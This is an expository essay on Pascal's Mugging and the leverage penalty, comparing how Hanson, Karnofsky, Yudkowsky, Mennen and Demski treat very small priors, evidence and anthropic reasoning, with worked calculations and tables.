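The problem does not depend on Hanson's reason for the low prior. Anyone who values lives linearly, maximises expected utility and changes their beliefs only by Bayes' rule can refuse an offer to save N lives only if they give it a probability below roughly 1/N. For a lifetime of the best possible evidence to bring them to even odds, their prior must be at least about 10^−(4 × 10^16). They can meet both conditions only if N is less than about 10^(4 × 10^16). A googolplex is far larger, so any prior low enough to justify refusing the stranger before seeing evidence is also too low for a lifetime of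 evidence to overcome.

For example, Yudkowsky asked in *Pascal's Mugging* whether a penalty on computation should lead him to believe that the universe is a crude simulation of his own mind, since this would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics. An ordinary computer has to keep 2^n numbers to store the full quantum state of n two-state particles. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A grain of sand a millimetre across has more than 10^19 atoms. If the prior probability is divided by the running time, the hypothesis that the whole grain obeys quantum mechanics starts more than 10^19 bits behind, and a lifetime of evidence supplies at most about 10^17 bits.

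A defender could instead count the steps on a quantum computer, which can handle such states directly. Real galaxies would still take more computation than lights on a backdrop. If the two look exactly the same from here, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so nothing you see can favour the galaxies.

One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* preferred a penalty on memory. A program that simulates X minds has to handle numbers as large as X, which takes at least log X bits of memory. If each of these bits halves the probability, the prior probability of X minds is at most 1/X. The reader would refuse the mugger, but would tell the physicist that she had enough evidence to overturn our model of the universe and that they should build a computer based on her equations to see if it works.

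That is what a scientist should say, but it is inconsistent with the penalty. A prior of one in a googolplex is equally low whether a swindler or a physicist makes the claim. Building a computer with a trillion bits of memory would show that a trillion bits are possible, but the penalty would still apply to the remaining 10^100.

### Can life experience justify the prior?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote GiveWell's post on expected value, tried to base a low prior on experience. One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that adds the equivalent of ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars each, to every beer's score. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70. The fewer reviews a beer has, the closer its score stays to the average.

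Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of an action. From experience, you think that the values of your actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unit of value doesn't matter. Someone now estimates that a particular action has a value of X, and the error in this estimate is also normal, with a standard deviation of s. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability density at each possible value v is proportional to

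exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(X − v)²/(2s²)).

This is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where the slope is zero. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

−v + (X − v)/s² = 0,

and therefore

v = X/(1 + s²).

If X is 10 and s is 1, the posterior mean is 5. If s is 10, the posterior mean is only about 0.1. Karnofsky thinks that the mugger's estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so he sets s equal to X. The posterior mean is then

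X/(1 + X²).

For large X, this is just under 1/X, so a bigger promise is worth less. The offer is worth about 0.001 if X is 1,000 and practically nothing if X is 3↑↑↑3. Karnofsky finds this intuitive because he thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100.

The result depends on the estimate's error growing with the promised payoff. If s were 0.1, the posterior mean would be 99 per cent of X, however large X was. In theory, then, Karnofsky's reasoner can believe in a payoff of any size if the estimate is precise enough. But the stranger can't supply an estimate with such a small, normally distributed error, because there is always some chance that the demonstration is a fraud or a hallucination. To overcome that possibility, the evidence has to offset the prior probability of such a large payoff, which is extraordinarily low under a bell curve.

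Karnofsky also allows for a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The table compares how much evidence you would need to reach even odds that an action is worth at least a given number of units. The log-normal figures use a median of one unit and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm.

| Value of the action | Leverage penalty | Normal prior | Log-normal prior |
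|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 3 bits | 77 bits | 7 bits |
| a million units | 20 bits | 7 × 10^11 bits | 143 bits |
| a googolplex units | 3.3 × 10^100 bits | about a googolplex squared | 4 × 10^200 bits |

The normal prior is far too strict even for a payoff of a million units. If one unit is a life saved, the inventor of a vaccine could never believe that the vaccine had saved a million people. The log-normal prior avoids this problem, but a payoff of a googolplex requires even more evidence under it than under the leverage penalty.

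A reader of *How much do you believe your results* objects that adjustments like Karnofsky's matter only when the errors are about as large as the real differences between the options. This is rarely the case if the real values have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Some options may then be thousands of times better than average, and a high estimate may be correct. This is a serious objection to using a normal prior for charities. It doesn't help with the mugger, though, because a tail fat enough for evidence to make a googolplex payoff credible would also be fat enough to make you pay without any evidence.

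*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), questions whether experience can justify this prior, since everyday decisions may not tell you so much about a sorcerer from another dimension. It also argues that reasoning this way would make you too sceptical of rare events.

A rough count supports this. If you make 100 decisions a day for 80 years, you will make about three million. If none of them affects a vast population, you can infer that decisions that do are probably rarer than about one in a million. Even the combined decisions of all 10^11 people who have ever lived would only lower that bound to around one in 10^17. Any improbability beyond that comes from the shape of the assumed curve.

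A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* similarly argued that if a lifetime of data is too little to overturn the low probability the leverage penalty assigns, it is also too little to establish that probability.

### The dogmatic reply

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* therefore builds the penalty into the prior, before any evidence comes in. The probability that you could have a given effect falls in proportion to the effect's size, and is zero for an infinite effect. Critics call this dogmatic because it requires extreme confidence for no apparent reason except that we dislike the alternative, whereas people normally decide what is true before deciding what to do about it.

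The essay answers that Occam's razor rests on a similar argument. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you initially thought every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely, the next toss still has an even chance of being tails. To learn anything from the first 99 tosses, you have to assume beforehand that some sequences, such as the simple ones, are more likely than others. Experience can't justify this assumption, because you need it to learn from experience. We accept it because we couldn't make progress without it, and the essay proposes accepting the dogmatic prior for the same reason.

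In the discussion, someone pointed out that usefulness is a weak defence even of Occam's razor. You could favour simplicity everywhere except in one case, where you favoured some complicated hypothesis, and still be able to learn. The essay's author had no good reply. The comparison also overlooks that Occam's razor lets evidence change our minds, whereas the dogmatic prior prevents this when the stakes are high enough.

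The essay argues that evidence can still overcome the dogmatic prior. On this account, a dogmatist ignores anyone who merely says that a huge effect can't be ruled out, but listens to a good reason for thinking that it has a small, but not tiny, chance of happening. Many ordinary gambles meet this standard. In a close election with N voters, for example, your vote might have about one chance in N of deciding the result, with an effect proportional to N, and the dogmatist can accept that as a reason to vote. A good reason can also be enough when the stakes are the 10^80 centuries of life in the visible universe. But when the stakes are a googolplex lives, even a very good reason is not enough, as in the physicist's case.

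Another commenter objected to giving anything a probability of zero, since powerful demons might conceivably be deceiving us about everything. The author answered that probabilities mainly describe how someone makes decisions. On this view, someone who gives infinite stakes a probability of zero is only saying that arguments about them won't affect what they do, and can still find such stakes conceivable.

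This policy is consistent, and it protects the dogmatist from any stranger with a story about infinite rewards. But another participant would want to stop ignoring infinite stakes after finding good reason to believe they were real. A dogmatist can't do this by updating on evidence, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

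## Can one refuse before the evidence and pay after it?

Most people would refuse to give the stranger five dollars on his word alone, but would pay once they had seen him open the sky. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that makes sense of this, and *Pascal's Muggle* contains two attempts. In one, you pay even though you are still sure the stranger is lying. In the other, you decide that the tiny prior probability you gave his claim was a mistake.

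### Paying a man you don't believe

In a second version of the dialogue, the stranger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars. You give this a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 and refuse, and he then opens the sky. You tell him the chance he is honest is still "so tiny that God couldn't find it with an electron microscope", but you give him the five dollars.

That morning, you would have put the chance of seeing such a sky below one in a billion. If the stranger's story makes the sight likely, seeing it has a likelihood ratio of at least a billion to one. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3, and the expected number of lives saved is

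(10^9/3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 = 10^9.

A billion lives for five dollars is an excellent bargain, even from someone who is almost certainly lying. Odds of a billion to one are also modest, because they amount to only about 30 bits, and in Xu's example, hearing someone's name already gives you 24.

If the stranger had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives, you would have started from a probability of 1/3↑↑↑4, and seeing the same hole in the sky would again have raised the offer's expected value to a billion lives. The number he names cancels out, so your response depends only on the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this is less stupid than being a Muggle, because you at least react to the hole in the sky.

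If your prior that the stranger will save N lives is exactly 1/N, the offer is already worth accepting before you see any evidence. Suppose five dollars is worth a millionth of a life. Then you should refuse at first only if your prior is below 10^−6/N, and pay after seeing evidence that favors the stranger's story by a billion to one only if your prior was above 10^−15/N. A complexity penalty can put your prior in this range, but only if the story takes between about 20 and 50 bits to describe, and 50 bits is about six characters of computer text.

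The table compares a prior of 1/N with the combined prior for a story of 1,000 bits. The last row assumes a 1 in 10^30 chance that you are hallucinating the whole scene, which limits how much evidence any scene can give you.

| What you have seen | Likelihood ratio | Expected lives, prior of 1/N | Expected lives, 1,000-bit story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 10^−301 |
| The sky opens | 10^9 | 10^9 | 10^−292 |
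| The most convincing scene possible | 10^30 | 10^30 | 10^−271 |

In the last column, the evidence would have to favor the stranger's story by about 10^295 to one before the offer was worth five dollars. So if you adopt the combined prior that Yudkowsky recommends, and the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, you keep your money no matter what the stranger shows you in the sky.

A prior of 1/N creates the opposite problem. If the offer is worth a billion lives in expectation, you would have to give the stranger everything you own. You would also have to prefer his offer to a guaranteed way of saving a hundred million people, even though you are surer that he is lying than of almost anything else. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious" and too clever, and he was nervous about someone who pays while claiming to believe that the chance of doing any good is 10^9/3↑↑↑3.

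Other reasons to pay are less exotic. One reader suggested that the stranger might be lying about the 3↑↑↑3 lives but still be able to save a billion. The leverage penalty for a billion lives is only about 30 bits, so evidence can overcome it. Another reader said that if the stranger runs the universe, it seems wise to do as he asks, whatever his reasons. Mowshowitz adds that the entertainment alone was worth more than five dollars.

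These are probably most people's reasons. But except for the possible billion lives, they would apply equally if the stranger had asked for five dollars and promised nothing, so they don't show that a leverage penalty leads you to treat his promise sensibly.

### A bet on the side

In 2017, Alex Mennen, a critic of the leverage penalty, proposed a test of whether anyone really holds the belief that this payer professes. After opening the sky, the stranger says that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then another claim, X, is also true. You would have thought X fairly unlikely beforehand, and you will later have a chance to bet on it with someone else.

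Suppose X is the claim that a particular star will explode within a week. You would have given this one chance in a billion, and a bookmaker now offers you odds of a million to one. If you think there is one chance in a thousand that the stranger is honest, the star has at least one chance in a thousand of exploding, and a one-dollar bet has an expected return of about $1,000. But if your probability that he is honest is only 10^9/3↑↑↑3, what he says about the star gives you no reason to change your estimate, and the expected return on your dollar is a tenth of a cent.

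Mennen expects you would be confused and wouldn't bet recklessly. But you would probably think you had learned something about X, and would take the bet if the odds were good enough. In that case, you don't really believe that the stranger's honesty has a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3.

The bet is useful because its stakes are ordinary. When you pay the stranger five dollars, nobody can tell whether you find him slightly credible or are multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. A one-dollar bet has no enormous payoff to make up for the tiny probability.

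A Muggle can reply that he believes the stranger is a Matrix Lord but doesn't believe in the 3↑↑↑3 lives, since a Matrix Lord could presumably blow up a star while lying about everything else. The stranger could try to block this reply by saying that the star will explode only if the lives are real, but a liar could say the same and then blow up the star to seem honest. So taking the bet doesn't strictly prove that the Muggle believes the promise. Still, it would be strange to trust the stranger about a star because he has just opened the sky, yet give his main claim no more weight than a probability of one in 3↑↑↑3 allows.

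### "You turned into a cat"

Yudkowsky's second attempt describes what he thinks he would do. He again refuses at first and admits that his probability must be around 1/3↑↑↑3. When the sky opens, he says "whoa", and then tells the stranger, "You turned into a cat." This is a joke from his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry watches a professor turn into a cat and realizes that the physics he trusted must be wrong. Yudkowsky says he will have to rethink a lot of things. He hands over the five dollars, asks whether he can pay another twenty and make some requests, and offers to listen to any explanation of why his prior was wrong.

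Bayes' rule doesn't allow you to refuse before the evidence and pay after it. Suppose you give a hypothesis a prior probability of 10^−100 and then see evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10^10 to one. Your new probability is about 10^−90, which is still negligible. Yudkowsky thinks you should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it seems or whether the prior was wrong. If your priors are good, evidence that strong for something false should turn up about once in ten billion opportunities, or once every 27 million years at one opportunity a day.

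This applies only to hypotheses that stand out enough for someone to write them down in advance. A hundred coin tosses should greatly change your beliefs only if they match a sequence that a stranger wrote down beforehand.

Suppose you think the odds against something are a quadrillion to one, then see evidence that favors it by a billion to one. By Bayes' rule, the odds against it are still a million to one. Yudkowsky would say that his original estimate of a quadrillion to one was wrong. One reader made a similar point about the cat, arguing that you can't just add "people can turn into cats" to what you know and leave everything else as it was. Either your senses have failed you, or you have to reconsider the physics and biology that made it seem impossible.

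Yudkowsky accepts that changing his prior after seeing the evidence is logically incoherent. He defends doing so on the grounds that he has limited computing power, and gives an example from mathematics.

Suppose you accept certain axioms, and someone asks whether a theorem, T, follows from them. You can't tell, so you give it a probability of 50 per cent. You then see a lemma, L, which seems to follow from the axioms and to imply T. You now give a probability of 90 per cent to L and T both being true. But L and T together can't be more probable than T alone, so you seem to have committed the conjunction fallacy.

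If someone asks you about T again, you will say 91 per cent. You have worked out more of what your axioms imply, without observing anything new about the world. A mind with unlimited computing power would have known these implications from the start. Yudkowsky thinks that if he saw the sky open, he would similarly realize that he had miscalculated his prior. The evidence wouldn't have to outweigh 1/3↑↑↑3, because that would never have been the right prior.

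### Evidence you only imagine

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has only imagined the sky opening, but he has admitted that he would take the stranger's offer seriously if he saw it happen. He also estimates that no evidence a person could receive has a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26). From these two claims, the stranger concludes that Yudkowsky must already give the story a probability of at least about 10^−(10^26), which makes the offer of 3↑↑↑3 lives overwhelmingly attractive.

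Yudkowsky still refuses to pay. He says the stranger has to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it, before he will revise his prior. He concedes that only a logically incoherent reasoner would say this.

Mennen reaches a similar conclusion to the stranger's, but with more ordinary numbers. Let H be the hypothesis that the stranger is telling the truth, and let E be the opening of the sky. H might be true whether or not the sky opens, so its probability can't be less than the probability that H and E are both true. Therefore

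P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H given E).

In Mennen's example, the chance of seeing the sky open is around 10^−12, and anyone who saw it would give the stranger about one chance in a thousand of being honest. This gives

P(H) ≥ 10^−12 × 10^−3 = 10^−15.

This is an enormous probability compared with 1/3↑↑↑3. You could start with 1/3↑↑↑3 and still give the stranger one chance in a thousand after seeing the sky open only if you had thought the sky's opening had a probability of at most 1,000/3↑↑↑3. That is indefensible, since the chance of hallucinating it is far higher.

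Mennen doesn't think the theorem is a good comparison. You changed your mind about T because L was new to you, but Yudkowsky has already thought of the sky opening and worked out how he would react. If he has enough computing power to do that, he has enough to revise his prior now. In Mennen's own comparison, someone gives the stranger one chance in 3↑↑↑3, then changes their answer to 10^−15 when a friend asks what they would think if the sky opened.

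Yudkowsky could reply that he doesn't know what he would conclude, since he has promised only to listen. But this doesn't help much. Suppose there is just one chance in a million that listening would bring him round to a probability of one in a thousand. His prior must then be at least

10^−12 × 10^−6 × 10^−3 = 10^−21.

Without such incoherence, someone who maximises expected utility and values lives linearly can refuse first and pay later only if they are still practically certain, when they pay, that the stranger is lying. Paying in that state of belief is what made Yudkowsky nervous.

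In the discussion after his essay, Mowshowitz defends a form of inconsistency too, but his begins when he hears the claim, before the sky opens. He says that merely hearing someone make the claim would raise his probability from something like 1/3↑↑↑↑3 to a number he could write with a single arrow. Seeing the sky open would raise it again, to an ordinary probability. But he also thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that somebody will try this mugging on him within a year, just for fun. If hearing the claim would raise his probability to 10^−300, say, then it must already be at least 10^−301, which is far larger than 1/3↑↑↑↑3.

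The inconsistency is less of a problem for Mowshowitz's position, because he refuses as a matter of policy and doesn't need to assign the claim a tiny probability. He chose the policy before he heard the claim, and he follows it until the sky opens, even if his probability after hearing the claim makes the offer look attractive.

### Changing your mind without Bayes' rule

Yudkowsky's change of mind would look less irrational if Bayes' rule were not the only acceptable way to revise a belief. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Abram Demski quotes Yudkowsky's remarks about the quadrillion to one and presents a theory from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that permits such changes. Jeffrey thought that beliefs should obey the laws of probability at any one time but could change in almost any way from one time to the next. Demski finds this attractive mainly because people can reach better conclusions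 by thinking longer, even if they observe nothing new.

One of the main arguments for always following Bayes' rule uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair to you but together guarantee you a loss. Suppose you now think the star would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding even if the sky opened and the stranger predicted the explosion. You also know that if you saw the sky open and heard the prediction, you would raise that chance to one in a thousand.

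A bookmaker who knows how you will react can profit from it. Today he pays you one cent for a ticket that entitles him to $1,000 if the star explodes. If the stranger never performs his demonstration, you cancel the sale and return the cent. You agree because you value the ticket at a ten-thousandth of a cent. If the stranger does perform the demonstration, you will value the ticket at a dollar and buy it back for 99 cents, leaving the bookmaker 98 cents ahead whether or not the star explodes. By also selling you a small bet that the demonstration will take place, he can make sure of at least a tiny profit if it doesn't.

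Demski points out that a bookmaker can exploit you this way only if he knows how you will change your mind. Someone who says, "If I saw a UFO land in my yard, I would believe I was hallucinating," has a plan, which a bookmaker can exploit unless it follows Bayes' rule or Jeffrey's slightly more general version for uncertain observations. But someone who says they wouldn't know what to think about a surprising mathematical proof until they had studied it has no plan to exploit.

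This supports part of what Yudkowsky says. If the sky opened and he was at a loss, he could discard his prior without being irrational. Demski notes that people often have good reason to lose confidence in a theory before they find a better one, for example after a run of surprises. He also shows that any change of belief can be written as a Bayesian update on "virtual evidence", which has a likelihood ratio but need not correspond to any observation. To go from 1/3↑↑↑3 to one in a thousand, you would need virtual evidence of about 3↑↑↑3/1,000 to one. Nothing you see could be evidence that strong, but finding a mistake in the argument for your prior could change your mind by that amount.

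But the theory doesn't help Yudkowsky refuse to learn from imagined evidence. Demski, whose advice is "Don't Predictably Violate Bayes", keeps conservation of expected evidence, the rule that your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one. Suppose Yudkowsky gives the sky a 10^−12 chance of opening, and expects that he would then give the stranger one chance in a thousand of telling the truth. The average is at least 10^−15, so his probability should already be at least that high.

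You don't have to trust every belief you might hold later. Demski gives the example of a psychedelic pill that changes your beliefs arbitrarily. Knowing that the pill would convince you of something is no reason to believe it now. Yudkowsky could likewise claim that seeing the sky would impair his reasoning, but then he couldn't present his change of mind as the correction of an earlier mistake.

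The choice matters if someone wants to build this behaviour into an AI. Yudkowsky suggested an AI that would reconsider its priors if it ever found strong evidence for something it had thought almost infinitely improbable. One reader asked why the AI wouldn't prevent this in advance. Before any such evidence arrives, it thinks an apparent miracle is far more likely to be a sensor fault or a hallucination than real. It therefore has a reason to modify itself to dismiss every apparent miracle, which would make it a Muggle permanently. If it instead expected its later judgement to be better, it would have a reason to raise its probability of a real miracle now.

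Yudkowsky first called this part of his proposal "a tad underspecified". When a reader said that this part still needed the real work, he agreed that it was very underspecified, like most of what anyone knows about reasoning with limited computing power. He wasn't sure that AIs would need it.

### How improbable can a claim be?

The stranger has another objection to Yudkowsky's prior. If you are well calibrated, about one in a million of the things you give a one-in-a-million chance will turn out to be true. The stranger asks whether Yudkowsky could make 3↑↑↑3 statements as confidently as he rejects the stranger's claim and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't. A person who made one statement every second for a century would make only about three billion.

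Yudkowsky answers that his fallibility can't be a reason to raise the probability of every hypothesis. If you didn't trust yourself with odds longer than a million to one, and so gave each ticket in a billion-ticket lottery one chance in a million of winning, the probabilities would add up to 1,000. So a hypothesis has to meet some condition that makes it worth taking seriously before you worry that you have been overconfident about it. Yudkowsky doesn't say what the condition is.

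Simplicity could be a reason to give the stranger's claim a probability far above 1/3↑↑↑3. In a fair lottery with 3↑↑↑3 tickets, each ticket has one chance in 3↑↑↑3 of winning. But somebody might have rigged the draw in favour of ticket number 1. You could give that possibility one chance in a trillion without doing the same for every other ticket, most of which have numbers too long for anyone to write down. The stranger's claim is like ticket number 1 because he can state it in a sentence. Mennen points out that the probabilities in a complexity prior add up to 1 without giving any easily stated claim a probability anywhere near as low as 1/3↑↑↑3.

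Mennen also questions what it means to give a claim such a low probability. A probability can normally be read as the odds at which you would bet. But to bet at odds of 3↑↑↑3 to one, you would need a stake whose value to you stayed proportional to its quantity over that whole range, and whether anything has such value is among the things the two sides dispute. With ordinary stakes, Mennen thinks the probability could only mean that you would act as if the claim were certainly false, whatever evidence you were likely to see. Yudkowsky says that evidence of that kind would change his mind, so it isn't clear to Mennen what he means by 1/3↑↑↑3.

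Mennen therefore suggests that nobody should give an empirical hypothesis a probability below about 10^−(10^26). He calls this a "strong Cromwell's rule", after the ordinary rule against giving any factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The ordinary rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the leaders of the Scottish church to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Mennen's limit matches Yudkowsky's generous estimate of the strongest evidence a person could receive, so evidence could still make even a hypothesis at the limit believable.

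The limit would be impossible to apply to every conceivable hypothesis, because there are infinitely many of them. But it causes no difficulty for the ones that a person could consider. There are roughly 10^(10^15) possible messages as long as everything your senses could tell you in a century. Even if each message stated a different hypothesis, and you gave every one of them a probability of 10^−(10^26), the total would be

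10^(10^15) × 10^−(10^26) = 10^(10^15 − 10^26),

which is practically zero. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 therefore doesn't force anyone to go below Mennen's limit.

A defender of the leverage penalty can answer that it rests on Hanson's counting argument as well as on that requirement. But nobody can be almost infinitely certain of that argument's assumptions, such as that you should think of yourself as a randomly chosen person.

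Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that Hanson's reasoning doesn't apply to you. In that case, you would judge the stranger's story by its complexity alone, and a story of 1,000 bits would have a probability of about 10^−301. Your overall probability would then be at least

10^−6 × 10^−301 = 10^−307.

Yudkowsky's point about probabilities that add up to more than 1 doesn't answer this, because the average of two priors that each sum to 1 also sums to 1. You could be far more confident in Hanson's argument and still get the same kind of result. To bring the probability down to one in a googolplex, you would need to put the odds that the argument is right at almost a googolplex to one.

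These higher probabilities make it easier for evidence to justify paying, but they also make it harder to justify refusing before the evidence arrives. Even at Mennen's limit, a promise of a googolplex lives is worth 10^(10^100 − 10^26) lives in expectation if you value lives linearly. Mennen can accept this because he thinks people's utility is bounded rather than linear. In 2017 he argued that anyone who did value lives linearly ought to pay. He withdrew this claim in a follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, because he had considered only a few salient outcomes, and a different selection could have given the opposite answer. When all the outcomes are included, the expected utilities don't converge, so someone with linear utility can't use them to decide whether to pay.

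## Does the leverage penalty apply to every version of the mugging?

Hanson's argument treats you as a random person, so it works only if there are 3↑↑↑3 other people you might have been. A mugger can try to get around the argument by promising something other than lives like yours.

### Pigs, rocks and paperclips

In the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*, Michael Vassar pointed out a threat that Hanson's argument doesn't cover. The stranger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs outside our universe. If harms add up, that would be worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

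If you could have been any human but not a pig, the number of pigs doesn't make your position any rarer. If the stranger picks one of eight billion humans, your chance of being picked is one in eight billion, a penalty of only 33 bits. Even if you care a trillion times less about a pig than about a person, that removes only twelve digits from a number too long for anyone to write out.

A defender of the penalty can count every creature that has experiences. Then only one creature in 3↑↑↑↑↑3 is the human who decides what happens to the pigs, so the full penalty applies again. Philosophers call the group from which you imagine yourself picked at random the reference class, and Hanson's counting doesn't settle how wide it should be. A wide class can lead you to false conclusions. There are roughly a billion insects for every human. Suppose that insects have experiences, that you have never been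 outdoors, and that you think it equally likely that the world has that many insects or none. If your reference class includes insects, you have only about one chance in a billion of being human in a world that has them. You would therefore bet at odds of a billion to one that there are no insects, and you would lose.

Someone else in the 2007 discussion suggested using rocks in the mugging if pigs count as minds. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* asked how Hanson's solution would work for Clippy, an imaginary AI that values only paperclips. If a stranger offers Clippy 3↑↑↑3 paperclips, Clippy can hardly reason that it might have been one of them.

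Yudkowsky's causal-graph version of the argument does cover these cases. A rock or a paperclip occupies a place in the graph just as a person does, so the same limit applies. One objection to Hanson's argument is that it is too specific, because a coin toss could decide as many lives as a person could. Yudkowsky's version avoids this objection because a coin toss is also a node in the graph.

But this version requires you to assume more. It is reasonable to be unsure which person you are, at least before you look at the evidence, but not whether you are a paperclip, because paperclips can't wonder what they are. To get the penalty, you have to assume that reality is shared equally among all nodes, whether or not they can think.

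### Many small harms

Another reader tried to construct a case in which a great many people have leverage. A Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each one, he offers a few carefully chosen people a deal. If they pay him five dollars, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so being one of them is not much of a coincidence. Nearly all of them refuse, and each refusal lets through a googolplex specks.

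This story requires more dust specks than its inhabitants' eyes could receive in a lifetime. Suppose each simulation has 10^11 people, 100 of whom get the offer. After a googolplex simulations, each new one receives 100 specks for every simulation in the previous googolplex, which comes to a googolplex divided by a billion for each inhabitant. If each person can receive at most 10^12 specks, a simulation has room for 10^23. Each of the 100 people who get the offer can then be responsible for 10^21 specks on average, far fewer than a googolplex.

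Hanson's argument therefore works as long as there is a limit to how much harm or benefit one person can experience, even if each person's fate depends on more than one decision.

### A payoff for you alone

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger offers the happy days to Pascal himself, so no other people are involved. Yudkowsky remarked in 2007 that spending 3↑↑↑↑3 years on a fluffy cloud is a far more intimidating thought than "eternal life in Heaven". Hanson's argument doesn't seem to apply to promises about your own life, because it is not unusual to be in a position to decide your own future.

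One reader imagined an ordinary-looking man who goes on television and asks every viewer for five dollars. He says he will shut down our simulation in a few months, then give an enormous number of years of happiness to those who paid and the same number of years of pain to those who didn't. Each viewer has the same power over their own future and none over anyone else's. In another version, a man with an immortality drug threatens to tie you up in a spaceship for the 3↑↑↑3 years that the universe has left.

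The reply was to count stretches of life instead of people. Yudkowsky's essay already measures the future of the visible universe as 10^80 centuries of life. Each century consists of causal nodes, whether those centuries belong to many people or to one.

Suppose you will live for L years if the man is telling the truth, and that he makes his offer in the first hundred. If you might be at any point in that life, your chance of being in the first hundred years is 100/L. The expected length of the life he offers is then

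(100/L) × L = 100 years,

however large L is. The complexity of his story reduces this further, so you can refuse. The same reasoning does little harm to modest hopes. Someone who expects cryonics to give them another thousand years has to accept a penalty of only about eleven.

You might object that you can't be in the three-billionth year of your life, because you remember only forty. The defender would answer that remembering only forty years is evidence against the man's claim, since almost every moment of a life of 3↑↑↑3 years comes with more memories than that.

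Stretching out the payoff therefore doesn't defeat the penalty, but concentrating it might. Another reader asked about a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. This involves only one person and one moment, so a penalty based on the number of people or moments wouldn't apply. A commenter in the 2007 discussion raised a similar case, a giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 humans. The commenter thought you might then expect to be a figment inside the giant mind, with overwhelming probability.

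That works if a mind has to be larger in proportion to how much it matters. But the argument doesn't show that an experience a million times as intense needs a million times as many nodes. Nick Tarleton proposed that the mugger should threaten to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility. Someone asked what such a unit was and how there could be so many. If a person cares only about the number of ordinary lives, the units are lives and Hanson's counting applies. But the penalty doesn't protect someone who cares without limit about intensity, or about anything else that isn't proportional to the number of nodes.

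### The bystander

A penalty on leverage alone has odd results for anyone who overhears the offer. One reader imagined bystanders watching the stranger talk to his victim. They have no power over the 3↑↑↑3 lives, so they seem free to believe him. A few might step forward to interfere, until others point out that interfering would make the rescue 3↑↑↑3 times less probable.

This can't be right as a rule for forming beliefs. The victim could ask a bystander how likely the story was. If the bystander judged it by its complexity and answered 10^−301, the expected benefit of paying would seem to far exceed the five dollars.

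The answer in the discussion was that the penalty should apply to your location as well as your leverage. If the stranger is honest, only one person in 3↑↑↑3 gets his offer, and only a few others are close enough to hear it. If fifty people are in earshot, being one of them is fifty times as likely as being the one who gets the offer, a difference of less than six bits. Everyone in earshot should therefore find the stranger's claim almost equally hard to believe.

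The reader who told the story of Catherine's lottery agreed that the crowd should believe what she believes, but thought this had nothing to do with location, because on her planet the man at the door is probably a prankster, whoever is looking at him. The reader also warned that a mugger with a clever story could get around this defence by promising 3↑↑↑3 years of satisfaction in a small population, or the creation of 3↑↑↑3 new people.

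The victim and the bystander agree only because so few people overhear the offer. Suppose all 3↑↑↑3 people watch on television as the stranger makes his offer to one of them. Seeing the offer is then no coincidence, so the viewers have no reason to apply the penalty. The person receiving the offer still has to apply it in full. She and a viewer could share and agree on everything they know, yet still disagree about how likely the stranger is to be honest by a factor of nearly 3↑↑↑3.

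### Two rules for finding yourself

How surprised you should be at your own position depends on which anthropic rule you accept. Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist, or from some reference class of them. The **self-indication assumption** also favours worlds with more observers like you, in proportion to their number.

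Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while you are asleep. If it lands heads, there will be one person, in a green room. If it lands tails, there will be ten people, one in a green room and nine in red rooms. You wake up knowing all this, then open your eyes and see that you are in a green room.

| Odds of heads to tails | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Before you open your eyes | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
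| After you see green | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Seeing green is certain if the coin landed heads and has a one in ten chance if it landed tails, so seeing green multiplies the odds of heads by ten under either rule. The self-indication assumption first multiplies the odds of tails by ten, because tails creates ten people who might be you, so the two factors cancel.

The mugging has the same structure. Heads corresponds to an ordinary world with one person, who gets the offer from a liar. Tails corresponds to a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, where a real Matrix Lord approaches one of them. Until he speaks, every copy has the same experiences as you. Under the self-sampling assumption, getting the offer lowers the odds of the Matrix Lord's world by a factor of 3↑↑↑3, which is the leverage penalty. Under the self-indication assumption, that world starts with 3↑↑↑3 times as much weight, so the penalty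 cancels out and only the complexity of the story counts against it.

This can happen even if the copies aren't exact. The mugger can say that everyone he would save wears a tag, and you can see that you don't have one. When a reader raised a case like this in 2013, Yudkowsky admitted that it sounded like a problem. He suggested that not having a tag might be evidence against a world where almost everybody has one, as it would be under the self-sampling assumption. But he thought this would probably bring back the Doomsday Argument.

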